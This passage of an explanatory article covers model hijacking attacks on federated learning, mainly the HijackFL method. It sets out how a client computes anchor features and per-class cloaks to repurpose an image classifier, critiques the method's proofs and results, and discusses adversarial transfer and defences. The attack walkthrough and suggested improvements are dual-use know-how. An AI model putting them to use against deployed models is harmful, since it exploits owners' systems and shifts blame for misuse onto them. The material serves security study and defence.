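# Hijacking Attacks on Federated Learning Models: How They Work, Detection and Defence

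## Federated learning and what it means to hijack a model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many devices or organisations, without gathering the data in one place. A hijacking attack makes a model perform a task that its owner never intended. For example, a stranger might get a firm's image classifier, built to recognise animals and vehicles, to sort handwritten digits. Federated learning matters to hijackers because every participant receives a working copy of the shared model, and some hijacks need little more than that.

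McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where a keyboard app predicts the next word better if it learns from what people really type. But that text includes private messages and passwords, and a company that stores all of it takes on a serious risk. They therefore left the data on the phone, which does part of the training and sends only the resulting changes to the model to the company's computers.

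### One round of training

A neural network has a long list of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. Even a small digit recogniser in McMahan and colleagues' experiments had 1,663,370 parameters.

In the federated version, a central server keeps the official copy of the model, called the global model, and the participants are its clients. Each round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the global model. Each client trains its copy on its own data, usually for a few passes, to produce a local model. It then subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends the difference, called its update, to the server. The server averages the updates, adds the result to the global model and picks clients for the next round.

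Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, gave a formula for the averaging step. In slightly different letters it reads:

G(t+1) = G(t) + (η/n) × Σ (Fᵢ − G(t))

Here G(t) is the global model in round t and Fᵢ is the local model of the i-th selected client, so each bracket is one client's update. The sum runs over the m clients the server selected, n is the total number of clients, and η (eta) is the learning rate the server uses to control how far the global model moves in one round.

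*Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HijackFL, the first hijacking attack on a federated model. Its experiments used 50 clients, with 5 selected per round, and η = 10, so each update had a weight of 10/50, or 0.2. Suppose one parameter of the global model is 0.50 and the five clients return 0.60, 0.40, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.70. Their differences from 0.50 add up to 0.25, a fifth of that is 0.05, and the new value is 0.55. This is the mean of the five returned values because, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, the average of the local models fully replaces the global model whenever η equals n/m, here 50/5. With η = 1, the same five updates would have moved the parameter only to 0.505.

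(McMahan and colleagues' original version gives more weight to clients with more data. Li and colleagues gave every client the same amount, so the two rules agree.)

In this set-up, a client has a fifth of the influence in each round it joins, and it joins about one round in ten.

Whether averaging parameters produces a good model can depend on whether the models being averaged started from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either original model. In federated learning, the server provides this common starting point by sending all selected clients the same global model at the start of a round.

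The server receives parameters but never the data used to produce them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that this is deliberate, because it protects the clients' privacy, and that it also prevents the server from checking how a client produced its update. The model owner is the party that uses the global model after training and is responsible for what it does. The owner often runs the server too, but does not have to.

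All this describes horizontal federated learning, in which the clients hold different records with the same features, such as phones that each hold their own user's typing. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different features of the same records. *HASSLE* (He and Chang, 2025) gives the example of an insurer that knows its customers' health and past purchases and works with a bank that knows the same people's loans. Each party runs its own part of the model and sends an intermediate result to a top model, which combines the results into one prediction. No party has the complete model. The parties also have to cooperate for every prediction, as *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, explains, whereas a horizontal client can use its own copy alone.

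### Features and the final layer

The attacks work on a model's internal features. A classifier can be viewed as two parts in sequence, a feature extractor and a final classification layer. Li and colleagues define the feature extractor as the model without that final layer. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each enters the feature extractor as 3,072 numbers. Its layers transform these numbers into a list of features, which capture the patterns that proved useful in training for telling the classes apart. The final layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the features and converts the scores into probabilities.

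The final layer receives only the features, so if two images produce the same features, the classifier returns the same answer for both, however different they look to a person. An attacker who can make a picture of a handwritten 3 produce the features of a truck will get the answer "truck", even though the final layer is working correctly.

### An object classifier that reads digits

*Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021), presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2022, introduced model hijacking as a distinct attack. In what has become the standard example, the original task is classifying images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes that include airplane, automobile, cat and truck. The hijacking task is classifying handwritten digits from 0 to 9, taken from the MNIST dataset.

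A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has no output for "seven", so the attacker privately assigns a digit to each of its ten classes, with airplane standing for 0, automobile for 1, and so on. When the model returns "automobile" for a digit image, the attacker reads it as 1. The mapping can be arbitrary, but it must stay the same throughout, and the original task must have at least as many classes as the hijacking task. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes that limit by training an extra layer that translates the model's raw scores into a larger set of classes. The attacker keeps this layer and releases the model without it.

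Two measurements are used to judge whether a hijack has worked. Utility is the model's accuracy on its original task, which should stay close to that of a clean model so that the owner suspects nothing. The attack success rate is its accuracy on the hijacking task. Salem and colleagues hijacked a photograph classifier to read digits by adding 40,000 digit images to its training data, after a separate network had disguised them to resemble the photographs. The resulting model read disguised digits with 99% accuracy, compared with about 10% for random guessing among ten digits. It still classified 89.2% of ordinary photographs correctly, about half a percentage point below a clean model.

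They did this with a centrally trained model. They also listed federated learning among the settings vulnerable to the attack, reasoning that the attack needs only the ability to poison training data. Li and colleagues later tried data poisoning in a federated setting and found that it worked poorly, so they looked for an attack that does not change the model.

### Hijacking and its neighbours

Several older attacks resemble hijacking. With the CIFAR-10 classifier as the target, they compare as follows.

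| Attack | What the attacker alters | When | Purpose in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Some of the training examples | During training | Cats labelled as dogs make the classifier less accurate |
| Model poisoning | The update that a client sends | During training | The parameters move towards values of the attacker's choosing |
| Backdoor | Training examples or an update, and usually the later input as well | During training, then in use | Any photograph with a white square in the corner comes back as "ship" |
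| Adversarial example | A single input | In use | One photograph of a truck comes back as "frog" |
| Hijacking | Training examples, parameters, or only the inputs | During training or in use | The classifier sorts digits for the attacker |

The rows overlap because hijacking is a goal and poisoning is one way to achieve it. Authors differ on how to separate the two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines data poisoning by what the attacker controls, namely a subset of the training samples. Salem and colleagues, and Li and colleagues after them, say that data poisoning aims to damage the model's accuracy, so they treat hijacking as a separate attack. Yet Salem and colleagues' own hijack inserts bad training data just as a poisoning attack does. The NIST definition is easier to work with because it lets one say that an attacker hijacked a model by poisoning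 its data.

Model poisoning requires federated learning or a similar setup, because the attacker must be able to submit parameters. It is also much more powerful than data poisoning. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 malicious participants to make a backdoor work half the time, whereas they would have needed 400 by poisoning data alone. A client that controls its own update can enlarge it to offset the effect of averaging. If each update has a weight of 0.2, the client can cancel that weight by multiplying its update by five.

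A backdoor and an adversarial example can produce the same wrong answer on the same picture. An adversarial example exploits the model's existing boundaries between classes, while a backdoor changes those boundaries beforehand. Some backdoors therefore require no tampering with the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird, regardless of who took the photograph.

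Salem and colleagues regard a backdoor as a special case of hijacking, in which the attacker's "task" is to give one fixed answer whenever the trigger appears. That is fair, but a full hijack demands much more. A backdoor trigger has to override everything else in the picture, whereas a hijacked classifier must still respond to what the picture shows. For example, it must give different outputs for a 3 and an 8, even in images the attacker has never seen. The same requirement separates hijacking from an ordinary adversarial example, which only has to cause one mistake.

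### The two harms

Salem and colleagues gave two reasons to worry about model hijacking. The first is accountability risk, the danger that a model's owner takes the blame for a task that someone else made the model perform. In their scenarios, an attacker turns a harmless public image classifier into a tool for recognising faces in pornographic films or for guessing people's sexuality from their portraits. Anyone who traces the service finds that it runs on the owner's model.

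The other is parasitic computing, which means running one's own task on a model that another party pays for. The attacker saves the cost of training a model and, more importantly in Salem and colleagues' view, of keeping one online. They quote Google's rates for hosting a model in Europe at 0.11 to 2.44 dollars an hour, or about 960 to 21,400 dollars for a year of continuous service. That would hardly ruin a company, and the attacker still has to prepare the hijack. Accountability risk seems more serious, since the damage does not depend on how much computing the attacker uses.

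The experiments do not go as far as the scenarios. In the test by Salem and colleagues that came closest to a sensitive use of faces, a CIFAR-10 classifier sorted celebrity portraits into eight groups, according to whether the person wore heavy makeup, smiled or had an open mouth. Its accuracy was 73.7%, which is far above chance for eight groups, but this task is far from recognising individuals.

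### Hijacks that change the model and hijacks that do not

In Salem and colleagues' hijack, the disguised digits change the model's parameters during training. Most later hijacks also change parameters, but by other methods. The attack by He and colleagues assumes that the attacker either controls the whole of training, as an outside contractor might, or uploads a ready-made model to a public marketplace. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Osmosis Distillation*, hid the second task in a small synthetic dataset of the kind that people download to adapt an existing model. They report that fifty samples per class were enough.

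HijackFL does not change the model's parameters. The malicious client trains and sends updates honestly, and uses its copy of the model only to work out what patterns to blend into digit images so that the global model extracts features of, say, trucks from them. Any hijacking attack that leaves the parameters exactly as honest training produced them can be called parameter-free hijacking.

Li and colleagues and Shi and colleagues follow the usual definition of model hijacking as a training-time attack, which is accurate for hijacks that use poisoning but not for HijackFL. In HijackFL, the attacker uses training only to obtain a copy of the model to study, and the model does nothing unusual until the attacker sends it a doctored image. Comparing parameters could not distinguish what Li and colleagues call the "hijacked global model" from a clean one. Expelling the client afterwards would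 not be enough to undo the attack, because the client would still have its patterns. By contrast, a hijack that relies on changed parameters has to get those changes past the server, and they then have to survive the averaging of later rounds.

In vertical federated learning, "hijacking" has a different meaning. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*, asked whether a single dishonest party could control the joint prediction. In their example, a bank and a financial company assess loan applications together, and the dishonest party replaces its share of an applicant's features so that a "not qualified" becomes a "pass". The model still has only one task, judging loans, and the attacker changes one decision at a time. As He and Chang use the term, it covers every attack in which one party forces the shared result. Some of these attacks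 also poison the training, while others begin only when the model is in use, so they too differ in whether they change the model's parameters.

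## How HijackFL repurposes the global model without changing it

In HijackFL, the attacker learns a pattern of pixels, called a cloak, for each class of its own task. To classify a new image, the attacker blends each cloak into a separate copy, sends the copies to the model and works out the class from the model's outputs.

### What the attacker has

The attacker is a single client in horizontal federated learning. Li and colleagues assume that it follows the protocol throughout and submits only honest updates. It has no special knowledge of the server or the other clients, but it can run any computation on its own copy of the model.

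The attacker also needs a labelled dataset for the hijacking task, such as images of digits with their correct answers. Once the owner deploys the global model, the attacker must be able to use it as a customer would, sending images and receiving a probability for each class.

Li and colleagues judge a hijack by utility and attack success rate. An attacker who doesn't change the model preserves its utility, so the only difficulty is getting the model to classify the attacker's images correctly.

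The attacker uses a technique adapted from adversarial examples. To make the model classify an image of a digit as "ship", the attacker looks for a cloak that moves the image's features close to those of a ship.

The word "cloak" and much of the notation appeared four years earlier in *Fawkes*, a privacy tool (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020). Fawkes lets people alter their portraits before posting them, so that a face-recognition model trained on the portraits learns the wrong features and later fails to recognise the person. It gives each photograph its own cloak, and a fixed limit keeps the change invisible. HijackFL has no such limit and uses one cloak for a whole class of images. A separate cloak for each new image would not work, because the attacker would have to know what the image showed before choosing which features to aim for.

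### Matching the two sets of classes

Suppose a classifier has four original classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) and the attacker wants it to sort images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The attacker reserves one class, here truck, to mean "not this digit". The other three each stand for one digit.

(Li and colleagues' own example is the same size, but it uses one original class both as the reserved class and as the target for a hijacking class. The attacker could not tell those two answers apart. The numbers in the example below are invented.)

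The attacker could simply assign the classes in order. Li and colleagues suspected that this would waste an advantage, because a photograph classifier does not scatter digits evenly over its classes. The attacker can measure these leanings by feeding its local model the same number of plain, uncloaked images of each digit and counting the answers. With 100 images of each, the counts might be:

| | Airplane | Automobile | Ship | Truck (reserved) |
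|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| Digit 1 | 60 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Digit 2 | 40 | 40 | 5 | 15 |

The attacker ignores the reserved column and takes the largest number left, 60, so airplane will stand for 1. After the attacker crosses out that row and column, the largest remaining number is 45, so automobile will stand for 0. That leaves ship for 2.

This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best choice available at each step and never goes back. The last digit can end up with a poor match, as it does here, since the model classified only 5 of the 100 twos as ships. Assigning ship to 0 and automobile to 2 would have matched 130 images in total instead of 110. Standard algorithms find the best overall assignment and would take almost no time with ten classes, so an attacker could probably improve this stage.

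### Finding a target for each class

The attacker aims for what Li and colleagues call an anchor feature, a list of features that makes the model almost certain of one original class.

To find the anchor for ship, the attacker starts with an image of random noise, r, and feeds it to the local model. The model returns a probability F_y(r) for the class y, which here is ship. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of the noise, step by step, to make this quantity smaller:

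−log F_y(r)

If the probability starts at 0.25, the quantity starts at about 1.39. The attacker stops once the probability passes 0.99, where the quantity is about 0.01. Li and colleagues allowed 500 steps. The attacker then records the features the model extracts from the finished image, just before the final layer. These features form the anchor, written Φ_y, where Φ (phi) is the feature extractor.

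The finished image doesn't have to look like a ship to a person, and the attacker can make it without a photograph of a ship. In the example, the attacker computes four anchors, one for each original class. The truck anchor is the negative anchor, Φ_y*.

### Computing the cloaks

A cloak is an image of the same size as the attacker's images. The attacker blends it into an image x as a weighted average:

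x ⊕ δ = αx + (1 − α)δ

Here δ (delta) is the cloak and α (alpha) is the weight of the image, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5. For example, if the cloak has the value 100 at both a white pixel on a digit's stroke (255) and a black pixel in the background (0), blending changes the two pixels to 177.5 and 50. The digit remains at half its original contrast, mixed with the cloak's pattern at equal weight.

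The obvious way to compute the cloak for a hijacking class h would be to make the distance between the cloaked images' features and the anchor as small as possible:

Dist(Φ(x_h ⊕ δ_h), Φ_y)

Here x_h is any of the attacker's images of class h, δ_h is the cloak for that class, and Dist is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. For the digit 0, the attacker would blend the cloak into its images of zeros and adjust the cloak until the blended images were all close to the anchor for automobile.

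Li and colleagues found that cloaks made in this way tend to be so strong that the model responds to the cloak and ignores the digit underneath. In the example, the model would classify any image with the cloak for 0 as "automobile", with the cloak for 1 as "airplane", and with the cloak for 2 as "ship". An attacker with an unknown digit could get any of the three answers by choosing the matching cloak, and would learn nothing about the digit.

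The negative anchor solves this. The full loss, the quantity that the attacker tries to make small, has a second term:

Dist(Φ(x_h ⊕ δ_h), Φ_y) + λ × Dist(Φ(x_other ⊕ δ_h), Φ_y*)

Here x_other is an image from any of the attacker's other classes, and λ (lambda) is the weight of the second term, which Li and colleagues set to 1.2. At each of 100 steps, the attacker takes some images of class h and an equal number from the other classes, blends the same cloak into all of them, and adjusts the cloak to reduce the loss. The cloak for 0 now has to move zeros towards automobile and ones and twos towards truck, which it could not do if it overwhelmed the digit.

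In effect, each cloak turns the photograph classifier into a detector for one digit. The network's existing layers tell the digits apart because the same cloak pushes different digits in different directions. The attacker searches for a cloak that produces this effect in a network that was never trained for it.

### Reading the answers

To classify a new image, the attacker makes three copies, blends a different cloak into each and sends all three to the deployed model. If the image shows a 2, the probabilities that come back might be:

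| | Airplane | Automobile | Ship | Truck (reserved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cloak for 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| With the cloak for 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
| With the cloak for 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The attacker ignores the truck column and finds the highest probability in the rest of the table, which is 0.88 for ship. Ship stands for 2, so the attacker reads the image as a 2.

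The probabilities matter when a cloak fails. Suppose the service had classified the copy with the cloak for 0 as automobile with a probability of 0.55. If the service returned only class names, the attacker could not choose between automobile and ship. With the probabilities, the attacker would still choose ship, because 0.88 is higher than 0.55. Returning only class names would therefore probably cause more errors, but it would not stop the attack.

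The attacker needs one query per hijacking class to classify each image. With nine digits as the classes, classifying 9,000 images takes 81,000 queries. This multiplies the computing bill if the model's owner pays it, but it also makes using the hijacked model slow and conspicuous.

### How well it worked

Li and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-100 as the original tasks. TinyImageNet-100 has 100 classes of objects, with 500 training images each. The hijacking tasks were to classify MNIST digits and traffic signs from GTSRB, which has photographs of signs in 43 classes. They kept only the ten largest GTSRB classes and scaled all images to 32 by 32 pixels. When CIFAR-10 was the original task, they had to leave out one digit or one type of sign because only nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes were free.

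They trained three network designs, ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2, for 200 rounds with 50 clients. The attacker computed its cloaks at round 150 and used them on the final model. For ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, the attack success rates were:

| Original task | Hijacking task | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST, 9 digits | 92.75% | 59.03% | about 11% |
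| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB, 9 signs | 75.45% | 50.60% | about 11% |
| TinyImageNet-100 | MNIST, 10 digits | 79.84% | 61.56% | 10% |
| TinyImageNet-100 | GTSRB, 10 signs | 67.33% | 58.08% | 10% |

Every figure is far above chance, while the attacks that Li and colleagues adapted from data and model poisoning reached only 5 to 22%. But the headline result of 92.75% is well above the others. On MobileNet-V2, the attacker would get about two in five answers wrong, which is too many for most real uses.

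The model's accuracy on its original task is a poor predictor of how easily an attacker can hijack it. On CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 was only about two percentage points less accurate than ResNet-18 on the original task, but 34 points less accurate on the cloaked digits. On TinyImageNet-100, ResNet-18 classified only 54.60% of the original task's photographs correctly, but it still classified four out of five cloaked digits correctly.

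Utility was the same with and without the attack: 88.03% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, for instance, in both cases. The design guarantees this, so it is hardly an experimental finding. (In one row of the results, for ShuffleNet-V2, the two figures differ by 0.41 points. The clean model's score in that row also differs from its score in the next row, where it should be identical, so this is probably a slip.)

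Li and colleagues also checked that the cloaks work as intended. They used the final global model to extract features from images of one digit and from photographs in the original class that stood for it, then plotted the features in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together. The plain digits and the photographs formed separate groups. With the cloak added, the digits largely overlapped with the photographs. A two-dimensional plot of one pair of classes can only illustrate the effect, but it is consistent with the high success rates.

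The attacker in these experiments had plenty of labelled data, including 54,000 digits for the first pairing, enough to train its own digit classifier. Small networks trained directly on MNIST classify more than 99% of its digits correctly and need one query per image. HijackFL would give such an attacker no gain in accuracy, only free hosting and a way to operate under someone else's name.

### Which parts of the design matter

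Li and colleagues changed the parts of the method one at a time and found that the greedy matching of classes was important. For traffic signs on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, it reached 75.45%, while assigning the classes in order reached 43.85%. It also helped in most of the other settings. The exception was digits on a TinyImageNet-100 ResNet-18, where the two methods did about equally well. Li and colleagues think this is because that model already tended to assign digits to the first few original classes, which are also the ones used when classes are assigned in order.

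The attack needed a separate cloak for each class. When Li and colleagues computed a single cloak for all the digits or signs together, success on the four pairings fell to 12.46%, 12.00%, 11.35% and 11.11%, close to random guessing. A single cloak would have had to send zeros to one original class, ones to another and so on.

Those four figures are identical for ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2, which would be very unlikely if the models had been telling the images apart. A likely explanation is that the attacker read every image as the same class. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 images, so always answering "1" would score exactly 11.35%, the figure reported for all ten digits. If that is what happened, the single cloak had hidden the differences between the digits. The test would then show that this search failed, but it would be weaker evidence that no single pattern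 could work. Li and colleagues nonetheless cite the result as grounds for dismissing adversarial reprogramming, an older method that adds one pattern to every input.

The weight α worked best between 0.5 and 0.7 because the attack needs both the image and the cloak. At α = 0 only the cloak is left, so the model gives the same output for every digit. At α = 1 there is no cloak, and the attacker can rely only on how the model already tends to classify the digits.

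The effect of the number of classes is harder to explain. Using traffic signs on TinyImageNet-100, Li and colleagues varied the number of hijacking classes from 2 to 10 and the number of images per class from 200 to 1,000. More images per class generally helped, since a cloak that has to suit many examples is more likely to suit new ones. Success also rose with the number of classes at first, peaked at around six or eight, and then fell. The initial rise is odd because a two-class task should be the easiest, given that random guessing would get half the answers right. A cloak may learn to reject other signs better when it has seen a greater variety of them, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They suspect some interaction between the network's design and the original task, but leave the question open.

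The attacker can also prepare for several hijacking tasks at once by computing a separate set of cloaks for each from the same copy of the model. These sets cannot interfere with one another because none of them changes the model. An attacker who used poisoning would have to fit every extra task into the same parameters.

### Whether the search finds the best cloak

In an appendix, Li and colleagues argue that the search for a cloak will always reach the best possible one. They note that the squared distance between two lists of features is convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl, with no lesser hollows where a search could get stuck. They add that its gradient, or slope, is continuous, and conclude that gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step downhill, must reach the bottom.

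This would be correct if the attacker could adjust the features directly. But the attacker adjusts the cloak, which affects the features only through the network's many layers, so a function that is convex in the features need not be convex in the cloak.

A network with a single unit is enough to show the problem. The unit is a ReLU, a standard component of image classifiers, which returns its input if that is positive and returns 0 otherwise. Let the cloak be one number, δ, let the only feature be ReLU(δ), and let the anchor be 1. The loss is then

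(ReLU(δ) − 1)²

This loss is 0 at δ = 1, which is the best cloak. For every δ below 0, the ReLU returns 0 and the loss is 1, so a search that starts at δ = −0.5 has a gradient of 0 and never moves. The gradient is also discontinuous, jumping from 0 to −2 as δ passes 0. ResNet-18 contains many layers of ReLUs, so the appendix's proof does not hold for the problem the attacker actually faces.

The attack does not depend on the proof. Li and colleagues chose 100 steps because they saw the search settle at around that point, and the resulting cloaks worked on ResNet-18. But a search can settle on a cloak that is not the best one possible. The published success rates therefore reflect only what one search achieved, and an attacker might do better by starting from several random patterns and keeping whichever cloak worked best on spare images. The low figures for MobileNet-V2 also do not prove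 that this design resists hijacking, because good cloaks for it may exist but be harder to find.

### Limits

HijackFL needs more original classes than hijacking classes, because it sets one original class aside for the negative anchor. A model trained on CIFAR-10 can therefore recognise at most nine of the ten digits. Li and colleagues say that all existing hijacking attacks have a limit on the number of classes. The attack by He and colleagues avoids this limit by using an extra layer, but it requires control over the model that a HijackFL client lacks.

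The limit may come from how the attacker reads the answers rather than from the cloaks. Because the attacker knows which cloak it put into each copy of the input, it could let automobile mean "yes" and truck mean "no" for every cloak, send one copy for each digit, and choose the digit whose copy got the highest probability for automobile. Two original classes would then be enough for any number of hijacking classes. Li and colleagues did not try this, and it would lose some of the benefit of matching each digit to a suitable class, so it is unclear how well it would work. Still, a model owner should not assume that a classifier with few classes is safe.

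Cloaked images can also differ noticeably from ordinary photographs, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because half of every pixel comes from a learned pattern. They suggest adding a term to the loss to keep the images close to real photographs in pixels as well as features, but they expect this to make the attack less effective. Shan and colleagues shifted the features of portraits with changes too small to see, but their task was easier in one respect because each cloak had to suit only one photograph.

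The experiments cover only small images and at most ten hijacking classes, all digits or traffic signs. Nobody has shown that HijackFL can make a model recognise faces or do anything else that would seriously embarrass its owner. Faces would be a much harder test, because two people's faces differ more subtly than a 3 and an 8, and blending in a cloak halves the contrast of those differences.

The evidence also comes from a single team. Li and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint on 4 August 2024, and in May 2025 the computer-science bibliography dblp still listed no conference or journal version. No independent replication or direct extension appears to have followed. When Shi and colleagues reviewed earlier hijacking attacks in March 2026, they cited other work on federated learning but not HijackFL.

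## Why patterns made on a client's copy work on the final model

A HijackFL attacker computes its cloaks on one version of the global model and uses them on a later version, which had trained for 50 more rounds in the main experiments. The attack therefore depends on transfer, where an input crafted on one model also works on another.

Transfer is best known from adversarial examples. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) describes how an image altered to fool one model often fools others that were trained separately. An attacker can therefore develop the altered image on its own model, called a surrogate, and use it against a target it has never seen. Transfer should be easier for HijackFL because the attacker's copy and the final model are two stages of the same training run.

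### The timing experiment

Li and colleagues had the attacker compute its cloaks once, at round 10, 50, 80, 100 or 150 of a 200-round run, and use them unchanged on the final model. The later the attacker computed them, the higher its success rate.

After the attacker computes its cloaks, each further training round changes the feature extractor's parameters, and so changes the features it extracts from a cloaked image. These changes are large early in training, when the model is still learning to tell its classes apart. Once the model has converged, meaning that more training hardly improves it, the clients' updates largely cancel out when averaged, so the model barely changes.

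The features do not have to stay exactly the same. In the worked example of the previous section, the cloaked 2 received a probability of 0.88 for ship, and the next highest probability was 0.11. If later rounds changed these to 0.60 and 0.30, the attacker would still read the image as a 2. Small changes to the model change the predicted class only for images whose top two probabilities were already close.

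The attacker cannot choose which rounds it joins, but it can keep every copy it receives and recompute its cloaks from the newest one. If the server picks 5 of 50 clients independently each round, a given client has a 52% chance of joining at least once in the last 7 rounds and a 90% chance in the last 22. A patient attacker would therefore usually work from a later copy than the one in the main experiments. Li and colleagues suggest that the attacker test each copy on its own data for the original task to see whether the model has converged. This would help an attacker that wants to compute its cloaks only once.

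Later copies are sometimes worse surrogates. Gubri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, or passes through the data, and used the version from each epoch to attack ten separately trained models. The attacks transferred best from epochs 51 to 55, just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, and less well from the fully trained version. They concluded that late training settles on features too specific to one model. That does not hurt a HijackFL attacker, because the target is a later version of the model the attacker copied and probably shares most of those features.

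### Attacking without a copy of the model

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, Li, Gao and Wang (2023), a different team from the one behind HijackFL, studied clients who train honestly, attack afterwards and never see the global model. They argue that this lack of access is realistic because an app can encrypt the model or seal it off from the phone's user, and they give Google's keyboard, Gboard, as an example. After training ends, the malicious clients pool their own data, train a surrogate on it and craft adversarial examples. These examples make the federated model misclassify images but do not give it a second task.

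Li, Gao and Wang split CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients and trained a ResNet-50 to 90% accuracy, with 10 clients taking part in each round. The attackers could change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The transfer rate is the share of altered images that fooled the federated model, counting only those that fooled the surrogate and whose originals both models classified correctly.

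The transfer rate was about 70% with data from 5 of the 100 clients and about 80% with data from 7. These figures depend on two standard techniques: training on varied versions of each image, and starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The techniques raised the rate from around 3% to 36% with one client's data and to 48% with two clients' data.

AutoAttack, a stronger method that combines several attacks, raised the results for 5 and 7 clients to 81% and 85%. It also explains the abstract's claim of "over 80%" with only 3% of clients' data, since the results section reports that AutoAttack passed 80% with 3 clients. (The paper is inconsistent about its best figure. The introduction gives 85% for 7 clients, while the results section gives it for 10.)

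The way the attackers trained the surrogate mattered as well as the amount of data. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Li, Gao and Wang measured these transfer rates between models that had reached the same accuracy:

| Surrogate | Against a federated model | Against a centrally trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Federated | 99.83% | 97.67% |
| Centrally trained | 71.94% | 91.48% |

A surrogate trained centrally on the data of 20 clients reached a transfer rate of about 90% against the federated model, well above the 71.94% for one trained on all clients' data. Li, Gao and Wang suggest that too little data makes the surrogate inaccurate, but that once there is enough, the main obstacle is the difference between central and federated training. When the attackers instead split their pooled data and trained the surrogate in a federated way, the transfer rate kept rising with more data and reached 99%.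 Dividing the data differently from the real clients made no significant difference.

The transfer rate was lower for a small convolutional network, at 76.32% from a federated surrogate and 56.59% from a central one. The near-perfect rate for ResNet-50 therefore does not hold for federated learning in general.

In an appendix, Li, Gao and Wang report the experiment closest to HijackFL's timing experiment. They saved copies of the model at epochs 20, 40 and 60 of a run that ended at about epoch 75, and crafted adversarial examples on each copy. These examples transferred to the final model at rates of 89.98%, 91.45% and 94.66%, respectively. As in HijackFL, later copies worked better, but even the earliest was a good surrogate.

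The same table wrongly gives 91.48% for an attack crafted on the final model itself. By the paper's definition, this rate must be 100%, because the images that fool the model are tested on that same model. The figure is identical to the one for attacks between two centrally trained models, which suggests a copying error. Measured against 100%, an attacker using the epoch-60 copy would lose about five percentage points.

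### How averaging and scattered data reduce transfer

To find out why centrally trained surrogates did worse against federated models, Li, Gao and Wang varied the federated training. The transfer rate fell when they spread the data over more clients, when each client held fewer of the ten classes, and when the server averaged more clients per round. For ResNet-50, the rank correlation between the number of clients averaged and the transfer rate was −0.79, where −1 would mean that the transfer rate fell every time the number of clients rose. The evidence on uneven data is more mixed, because two of their measures of unevenness had no significant effect with the small network.

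They also offer a mathematical argument for averaging. A model's expected error on adversarial examples has a part shared by all models trained the same way and a part that comes from random differences between them. Averaging n models divides the random part by n. But the experiments are better evidence than this proof, because the proof is about averaging the outputs of n independently trained models, whereas a federated server averages the parameters of models that started the round identical.

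Neither effect protects the model from a client that holds a copy of it. An attacker who trains a surrogate has to imitate the effects of averaging and of other clients' data, while a HijackFL attacker receives a model that already includes them. Averaging more clients might even help HijackFL, because the random parts of the updates would cancel out more completely and the global model would probably change less between the attacker's last copy and the end of training. Nobody appears to have tested this. Li, Gao and Wang advise defenders to average more clients per round, but that advice suits systems in which clients cannot access the model.

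### What a copy is worth to an attacker

*Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) compares attacks by insiders and outsiders. The insider is a client that crafts adversarial examples on its own model and sends them to other clients. In one scenario, a client uses its copy of a shared spam filter to write messages that get past the other clients' filters. The outsider takes no part in the training and has to craft its examples on a surrogate model, which in these experiments was a federated model trained from a different random start.

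They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients and trained MobileNet-V2 networks in three ways. In ordinary federated averaging, all clients end up with the same model. In a personalised method called FedEM, the clients jointly train several models and each client mixes them in its own proportions. In the third, each client trains alone. The victims' average accuracy was:

| Training | Ordinary images | Insider's attack | Outsider's attack |
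|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| FedEM | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Each client alone | 38% | 33% | 38% |

Under federated averaging, the insider does not need its attack to transfer, because it has the same model as the victim. On CIFAR-10, an outsider with a similarly trained surrogate model did almost as well. The insider's advantage was larger on other data. Outsiders left the victims with 13% accuracy on a task using celebrity portraits and 25% on fake news detection, while insiders reduced both to 0%.

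Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of different clients' models. The average distance on ordinary images was 0 for federated averaging, 6.82 for FedEM and 24.2 for clients training alone. Attacks transferred less as the distance grew, and the team based its defence on this finding. When clients continued to train the shared model on their own data after federated learning ended, their models also drifted apart and attacks between them became less successful. Too much of this extra training lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

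HijackFL's experiments attack the global model exactly as the server left it. An owner who trains the model further on its own data before deploying it would move it away from the attacker's last copy, which could stop the cloaks from working. It is unknown how much extra training this would take.

### A bound on the gap between two clients

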